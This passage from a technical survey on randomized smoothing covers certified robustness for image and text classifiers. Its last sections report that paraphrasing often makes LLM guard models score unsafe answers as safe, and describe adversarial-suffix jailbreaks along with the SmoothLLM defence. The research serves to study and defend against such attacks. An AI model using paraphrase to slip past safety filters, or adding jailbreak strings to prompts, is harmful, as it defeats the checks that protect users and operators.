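Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, extend the limit to every noise distribution, including noise linked across pixels. For a guarantee to hold for all base classifiers, shifting the noise by any allowed change must leave its distribution almost the same. Otherwise some base classifier could tell the two distributions apart, and its vote would change. The corners of an ℓ∞ ball lie ε√d from the centre, and at least d/2 perpendicular directions reach about that far. The distribution must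 stay almost the same under a shift along each of them, so the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d gives almost the best ℓ∞ radius that smoothing can certify. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, compute ℓ∞ radii with a general method from Yang and colleagues (2020) and describe these radii as inherently small.

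Whether the noise eventually drowns out the image, as Blum and colleagues expect, depends on what the extra pixels contain. Shrinking the photograph to 56 pixels wide by averaging 4 × 4 blocks lowers √d to 97, and an attacker who changes every original pixel by at most ε still changes each averaged pixel by at most ε. If the system adds its noise to the small version, the same ℓ2 radius gives four times the ℓ∞ radius, but the classifier has to recognise a smaller picture under the same noise. The proofs also don't apply to methods that use more than the vote shares, such as deterministic verifiers.

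### One noise level for every image

The best σ differs greatly between images, so Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed classifier to choose it. Their CIFAR-10 results show how much worse a fixed σ performs. Multiscale is the best earlier method that varies σ.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
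| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| σ chosen by second classifier | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Sun and colleagues report a 15.6% relative gain over Multiscale at a radius of 0.5, or about 6 percentage points. At every radius shown except 2, at least one fixed σ still does better than their method. Part of their lead at radius 2 may come from having retrained their classifier for the varying noise but not the fixed-σ classifiers.

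The method takes 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. It splits the permitted 0.1% chance of error equally between two certificates, which shrinks the radius for a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies by only about 1%. The loss is more serious when the choice of σ has a smaller certified radius than the label, because the guarantee then covers only the smaller radius.

### Average certified radius as a score

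Researchers often reduce a row of such a table to one number, the average certified radius, which counts a wrong label as zero. In 2024 Sun and others criticised using this number to rank methods, and simple arithmetic shows two of the problems with doing so.

Improving images that are already safe can raise the average certified radius more than fixing failures does. With σ = 0.5, raising the correct label's vote share from 99% to 99.99% on one image adds 0.70 to its radius. Raising the share from 45% to 60% on another image turns a failure into a certified correct label but adds only 0.13. A training method can therefore raise the average by concentrating on easy images and neglecting hard ones.

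A useless classifier can also get a high average certified radius. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat is right on 10% of them, and its vote is always unanimous. With σ = 10 and 100,000 copies, each correct image gets a radius of about 38, so the average over all images is 3.8, far above any in Ghiasi and colleagues' table. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii would show that this classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

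### Certifying with fewer copies

Certifying a photograph with 100,000 noisy copies takes minutes, which is too slow for most uses. Researchers have tried to speed this up by using better statistics, approximating the network, or accepting a weaker kind of guarantee.

Better statistics are the safest of these. With an ordinary confidence interval, a tester has to fix the number of copies in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that are valid at every sample size at once, so the tester can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Lin and colleagues tested one such method, published by Voráček in 2024. It took 1.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and 24.9 seconds per ImageNet photograph instead of 123.5. For networks trained on noise, certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of ordinary smoothing at every radius they report. The permitted chance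 of error per image stays the same.

Lin and colleagues propose a faster method, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which hardly runs the network at all.

1. Run the network once on the image and compute the gradients of its internal features.
2. Treat the network as linear around the image, and use the gradients to estimate how Gaussian noise would spread the class scores.
3. Replace this spread with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1.
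4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading class comes first, and put the lower confidence bound into the usual radius formula.

The method takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, it cut the time for one small network from 691 seconds to 1.4. Lin and colleagues say the method preserves the formal guarantee and doesn't need a network trained on noise.

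Their own results contradict this. The confidence bound in step 4 covers random error in sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not the difference between that distribution and the real network's votes. They prove a bound on part of this difference, but only where the scores vary little, and the radius doesn't include that bound. For σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.5 requires a vote share of at least 84%. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, their method reports a correct label and at least this radius for 81.1% of images. When they counted real votes on the same kind of network, only 0.8% of images qualified. The noise has a typical length of 28, and a linear approximation can't be expected to hold that far. The radii from this method are therefore estimates, and they seem to be very inaccurate for networks trained without noise.

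Zargarbashi and colleagues openly weaken the guarantee. They first run the full certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images, then choose a threshold that the network's score on a single noisy copy rarely exceeds for images without a certificate. For a new image, the system takes a vote over 50 noisy copies to get the label, then checks one more against the threshold. This reduces the number of network runs per image from 2,000 to 51. On ImageNet, the share of images with a certificate (right or wrong) falls from 70.1% to 56.1% at a radius of 0.14, and from 54.7% to 29.0% at 0.5.

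In return, the user accepts that up to 5% of future inputs may get approval although an attacker has changed their label. The measured rate at a radius of 0.14 was 2.3%. To allow for the attacker, the threshold has to meet a stricter rate on the unaltered calibration images:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ )

With σ = 0.5, this rate is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. A few hundred images can't establish a rate as low as 0.08%, so the basic method certifies nothing at r = 0.75.

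The 5% is an average over inputs, so the method could fail every time on some images and never on others. This average allows for an attacker who makes the worst possible change to each image, but it assumes the images arrive at random. An attacker who can choose which image to alter can pick one on which the method fails. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest uses such as auditing large data sets, where an average is what matters.

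They also describe a mixed system that runs the full certificate only when the faster check rejects an image. It certifies 72.4% of images at a radius of 0.14, using 829 runs on average. That is slightly more images than the full certificate alone certifies, but some of the approvals may be mistaken, so the user still has only the average guarantee.

### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems discard a noisy copy before the vote if it couldn't occur in practice or if the network isn't confident about it. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the usual radius formula can then give a false guarantee.

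Suppose a system discards nine out of ten copies and labels 90% of the rest "3". Putting 90% into the formula with σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.64, but the theorem doesn't justify that radius. Only 9% of all the copies were kept and labeled "3", and the theorem limits how fast that 9% can change. It doesn't limit the 90%, because the share of copies kept also changes as the image changes.

The simplest example from Khilji and colleagues has a single input value and σ = 1. The system discards noisy copies with values from −1 to 1, labels those below −1 as 0, and labels those above 1 as 1. At an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the remaining copies get label 0, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the system's label changes at an input of zero, which is 0.1 away. Khilji and colleagues prove that the share among the remaining copies can't guarantee any radius by itself, because for any share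 below 100%, some filter makes the label change arbitrarily close to the input.

The correction is easy and needs no extra runs of the network. The tester divides by the number of all copies, including the discarded ones, and uses the shares of the two leading labels in the theorem:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(s_A) − Φ⁻¹(s_B) )

In the example, s_A is 18.4% and s_B is 13.6%, which gives exactly 0.1. The usual formula remains valid if the set of copies the system keeps is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It is therefore safe to keep only copies whose pixel values lie within a fixed range, but a confidence filter generally isn't safe.

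Khilji and colleagues tested this on the published CIFAR-10 model of AuditVotes, a method that keeps only confident copies. With σ = 0.25 and a confidence threshold of 0.9, the system discarded about half of the copies. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 60.1% under the usual formula and 32.0% under the corrected one. Ordinary smoothing without a filter reached 39.2%, so the filter's apparent benefit came entirely from the wrong formula. The researchers then searched around 128 images and confirmed a change of label inside the stated radius for 12 of them. A more thorough search might find more.

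For one filter, which keeps copies that fall within two bands along a chosen direction, a more specialised proof certified more images than the simple correction. Of 2,000 test images, the specialised proof certified 892 at a radius of 0.2 and the simple correction certified 725. Smoothing without a filter certified 948, so someone who only wants a large certified radius has no reason to filter in either experiment.

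### Rounding errors

The smoothing theorem assumes exact numbers and perfectly Gaussian noise, but a computer rounds both. Suppose the computer draws noise in steps of 0.01. Noisy copies of a pixel with value 0.200 always have 0 as their third decimal, and copies of a pixel with value 0.203 never do. A base classifier that uses only this digit could label every copy of the first image "cat" and every copy of the second "dog". With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the procedure would certify "cat" to a radius of 1.91, although the second image, only 0.003 away, gets the label "dog".

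Real computers use far smaller steps, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would make a network depend on the last digits. The danger is greater if someone deliberately builds a classifier to get false certificates, for example to pass an audit. In 2023, Voráček and Hein published a version of smoothing meant to stay valid in computer arithmetic. Khilji and colleagues round every bound in the safe direction, which they note covers the step from vote counts to radii but not rounding in the noise or the network.

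## Text classifiers and language-model filters

A tester can add a little Gaussian noise to every pixel of an image, but can only keep a word or replace it with another. Distances such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞ therefore can't define a meaningful change to a text, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) point out in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*.

The simplest substitute is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. "I really like the movie" and "I truly like this movie" are at distance 2 but mean the same thing, while "I really hate the movie" is at distance 1 from the first and means the opposite. The correct label normally stays the same within a small enough norm ball around an image, but changing one word of a text can reverse its label.

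The tester has to check whether each change altered the text's correct label. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, want human annotators to do this. They don't count an altered text as an adversarial example if annotators give it a different label or can't decide on one.

### Random changes to words

Testers mostly use four kinds of change.

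- Random typos swap neighbouring characters, as in "thakns" for "thanks". They rarely change the meaning.
- Synonym substitution replaces words with others from a table. Testers often build the table from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that put words with similar uses close together. Antonyms have similar uses too, so Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, adjust the vectors to move antonyms apart.
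- Masking replaces random words with blanks. It can't introduce a misleading word, but it may hide the only word that determines the label.
- For a paraphrase, a language model rewrites the whole text. This is closest to how people vary their wording, but it also needs the most checking.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that should not affect the correct label, and count how often the prediction changes. The table gives failure rates for five classifiers that label tweets to airlines as positive, negative or neutral. Three are commercial services, and two are research models built on the language models BERT and RoBERTa. The last row reports a different kind of test, in which the correct labels are known.

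| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Replace neutral words | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Add a random link or username | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
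| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |

Invariance tests work on unlabelled tweets, but a classifier that always predicts "positive" passes all of them. CheckList therefore also includes simple examples with known labels, often built from templates, and directional tests, where the change should move the prediction a certain way. For instance, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the prediction more positive.

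Four of the five classifiers failed far less often on typos than on a negation at the end of a sentence. Similarly, a BERT model for detecting duplicate questions failed 98% of tests with pairs such as "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" and "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?", which it should have classified as different questions. These results date from 2019 and 2020, and current models probably do much better.

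### Changing a single word

CheckList's invariance tests use changes that a person expects to be harmless. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, a team based largely at MIT, instead tried every word in a classifier's vocabulary. They took each sentence that the classifier labelled correctly and put the new word in every position in turn. If the label changed for at least one position, they counted the pair of sentence and word as a flip. This gives two measures:

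κ(w) = the share of sentences that the word w can flip

ρ = the share of sentence-word pairs without a flip = 1 − the average of κ(w) over the vocabulary

With four sentences and a vocabulary of five words, there are 20 pairs. If three of them flip, ρ is 85%.

For a BERT classifier, the exact ρ was 90.9% on news topics and 83.8% on movie reviews. Computing it on one graphics processor took 197 hours for the news topics and 115 hours for the reviews. The most harmful 0.1% of words could change the classifier's label for up to 38.7% of the news texts and 49.4% of the reviews.

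With a ρ of 90.9% and a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, roughly 2,700 words can flip the label of an average news text. The texts have 43 words on average. If each of the harmful words works in only one position, replacing a random word with another random word changes the label about 0.2% of the time, so random testing could still make the classifier look stable.

ρ also ignores meaning. Replacing "like" with "hate" in a review counts as a flip even though the new label is right. When Xu and colleagues measured attack success rates, they therefore counted only altered texts that an automatic measure rated as similar to the original. One-word changes still succeeded on 82.7% of the news texts and 93.5% of the reviews. People judged that 87% and 93% of the altered texts kept their original label, which lowers the success rates to roughly 72% and 87%.

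Retraining on texts with one word changed helped, but less than ρ suggests. On the reviews, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% for training texts but only from 77.2% to 83.1% for test texts. The one-word attack still succeeded 61.8% of the time. These values of ρ come from a faster search that tries the most promising replacements first and stops after a run of failures. The search misses some flips, so it overestimated ρ before retraining, giving 86.4% instead of the exact 83.8%.

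### When a search finds nothing

Any incomplete search for failures can make a classifier look more robust than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari argue that one valid paraphrase that changes the label proves a weakness, but a failed search shows only that the paraphrases it tried didn't change the label.

One study tested FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial news, on 185 sentences that the model labelled correctly. It generated up to 40 usable paraphrases of each sentence and searched random subsets of them for changes of label. The search found a change for at most about 11% of the sentences with 4 paraphrases each, 31% with 25, and 39% with all of them. Someone who stopped at 4 could have reported that about 89% of the sentences were robust.

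If a search finds no paraphrase that changes the classifier's label for any of 300 randomly chosen sentences, the rule of three puts the search's success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That confidence interval doesn't cover other searches, which might succeed much more often with better paraphrases.

A failed search would be stronger evidence if every valid paraphrase were close to one the search had tried. But the number of paraphrases needed for this grows exponentially with the number of independent ways to vary a sentence. In the FinBERT test, the paraphrases left most of the important direction unexplored, with a typical gap of 83% of the permitted distance. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend reporting a failed search together with the procedure used to choose its candidates.

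A paraphrase that changes the label is convincing evidence of a failure only if it has the same meaning as the original. In this experiment, a second language model measured how close each paraphrase was to the original, but such models can rate a sentence as close to its opposite. A person therefore needs to check the paraphrases that change the label, which doesn't take much work because the others can be skipped. To test whether a confirmed failure persists, the tester can paraphrase the failing text and apply the same decision procedure as for images.

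### Certificates for changed words

A 30-word text with ten synonyms for each word has about 10³¹ possible versions, far too many to test. Ye and colleagues instead adapt randomized smoothing, using random word substitutions in place of Gaussian noise.

1. Give each word a list of synonyms that the attacker may use, and a usually larger substitution set for the random changes.
2. Make many copies of the text, replacing each word with a random member of its substitution set.
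3. Classify the copies and compute each label's share of the vote.
4. For each word, find the smallest share of its substitution set that also belongs to the set of one of its synonyms. Multiply these overlaps together and subtract the product from 1 to get q.
5. Certify the label if it leads every other label by more than 2q.

Suppose that only "truly" and "great" have synonyms in the sentence "A truly great film". If the attacker replaces "great" with "superb", 90% of the possible random substitutes stay the same. For "truly", at least 95% stay the same, whichever synonym the attacker chooses. If the attacker replaces both words, random copies of the original and altered sentences can still match 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time, so no label's share of the vote can change by more than q = 14.5 percentage points. If the vote is 80% "positive" and 15% "negative", the attacker can at most change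 it to 65.5% and 29.5%, so the label stays "positive".

A word-substitution attack cut an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB movie reviews from 91% to 20.1%. Ye and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT, which holds even if the attacker replaces every word with a synonym from the table. The size of the substitution sets has a similar effect to σ in Gaussian smoothing. For a smaller network, certified accuracy was 65.6% with sets of up to 20 words, 81.2% with up to 100 and 65.1% with up to 1,000. Larger sets make the vote harder to change, but eventually the altered copies become too garbled to classify.

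The certificate covers only synonyms in the table, but an attacker can use others or misspell a word. Zeng and colleagues therefore use random masking, which doesn't depend on what the attacker puts in place of a word. In their example, masking leaves three of the five words in "I truly like this movie" visible.

| Masked copy | Label |
|---|---|
| I … like … movie | positive |
| I truly … this … | negative |
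| … truly like … movie | positive |
| I … … this movie | neutral |
| … truly like this … | positive |

The vote returns "positive", with three of the five copies. A changed word can affect only the copies that show it, which makes a guarantee possible. If a text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes d words, the share of copies that show at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

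where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. Suppose a news text has 40 words and each copy shows 4. If the attacker changes 5 words, Δ is 43%. If 95% of the original copies get the correct label, then even if the attacker turns all of that 43% against it, the correct label keeps 52% of the vote and wins. If the attacker changes 6 words, Δ is 49% and the guarantee fails. In practice, a Clopper-Pearson lower bound replaces the 95%.

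Zeng and colleagues use a less cautious formula. Only copies that had the correct label can lose it, so they multiply Δ by β, the share of correct labels among the original copies that show one of the words to be changed. They approximate β by the share among all copies. If that share is 90%, their formula puts the correct label's vote after five changes at 51.6%, compared with 47.3% under the cautious formula.

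The average isn't a safe substitute because the attacker chooses which words to change. In the example, every copy that shows "like" is positive, so β for that word is 100%, although only 60% of all copies are positive. The published figures are therefore estimates, not full guarantees. By these estimates, at least half of a set of news texts keep their label when an attacker changes up to 5 words, and at least half of a set of movie-review sentences keep theirs when an attacker changes up to 2. Heavy masking also lowers accuracy. On the news texts, accuracy fell from 96.2% with 40% of the words masked to 91.1% with 90% masked. On the review sentences, masking 90% of the words made the classifier useless.

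A certificate that a classifier's label won't change if any one word is replaced can imply that the classifier makes an error. If such a certificate holds for "I really like the movie", which the classifier labels positive, the classifier must also label "I really hate the movie" positive. The topic of a news story usually depends on many words, so this kind of certificate suits topic classification better than sentiment classification.

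Masking also helped against actual attacks. Under one synonym attack on the news texts, accuracy was 15.8% for an ordinary classifier and 55.1% with a vote over masked copies. Averaging the classifier's scores instead of counting votes gave 42.7%. Zeng and colleagues found that voting can misdirect attacks that follow small changes in the scores, so part of the apparent gain may come from a less effective search. *RobustMask* (2025) applied masking to models that rank texts.

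### Safety filters under paraphrase

Many chatbots use a guard model, a separate classifier that flags harmful requests or answers. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six open guard models on paraphrased answers. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

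Their label flip rate is the share of answers with at least one paraphrase that gets a different label. They report it separately for answers that the guard model first scored as confidently unsafe (at most 0.25), ambiguous, or confidently safe (at least 0.75). The sizes in the table are in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
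| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Paraphrasing hardly ever made a confidently safe answer look unsafe, but it often made a confidently unsafe one look safe, which is the more dangerous mistake. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some of the unsafe groups were very small, so comparisons between the models aren't reliable.

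A label flip rate is much higher than the chance that any one paraphrase changes the label, because it counts an input if at least one of its paraphrases does. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of changing the label, 15 paraphrases would produce at least one flip 54% of the time. Some flips may be correct, since some paraphrases probably changed the meaning of the text. A language model with 4 billion parameters both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning, and its precision on a standard test of sentence similarity was just over 90%.

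To make the scores more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos compute one target score for each set of paraphrases and train the guard model to give every paraphrase in the set that score. Using the average as the target often gave the lowest flip rates, but it raised scores and lowered accuracy. Their preferred target is lower when a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest. With this target, the average flip rate of the larger Llama Guard fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

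The improvement carried over only partly to styles that weren't in the training data, such as legal or pirate language. For the larger Llama Guard, the flip rate for confidently unsafe answers in these styles fell from 58.3% to 37.0%, but for confidently safe ones it rose from 6.5% to 10.0%. The larger Granite Guardian also became less consistent on confidently safe answers.

### Voting over altered prompts

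Some jailbreaks add a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence that relies on these strings being brittle. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a string's characters reduced the attack success rate to below 1%.

1. Make N copies of the whole prompt, and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
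2. Run the language model on every copy, and use a checker to decide whether each response is objectionable.
3. Take a majority vote over the checker's decisions.
4. Return a random response from among those that agree with the majority.

The guarantee assumes that the added string is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of the string's characters change and works otherwise. The probability that a random copy stops the jailbreak is then the probability that at least k of the changes fall in the string. Suppose a prompt has 200 characters, 50 of them in the added string, and the defence changes 20 characters per copy. If k = 4, this probability is 79%, ignoring the small chance that a random replacement is the same as the original character. A vote over ten copies stops the jailbreak with probability 99%.

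Unlike the theorem for Gaussian noise, SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on a property of the attack, k-instability, that the defender can't check when a prompt arrives. Robey and colleagues call k-instability a simplifying assumption and support it with tests on known attacks. The assumption is, in effect, that every jailbreak is a brittle failure. If a jailbreak persists under random changes, the guarantee doesn't apply. Adaptive attackers have overcome filters of this kind.

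The vote also depends on the accuracy of the checker, which may change its decision when a response is worded differently. Every copy requires another run of the language model, and the altered characters make ordinary answers somewhat worse. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce this loss of quality with changes that preserve meaning, and uses a small trained network to choose among them. It reports a better balance between robustness and ordinary performance than other defences in tests with three language models and three attacks.
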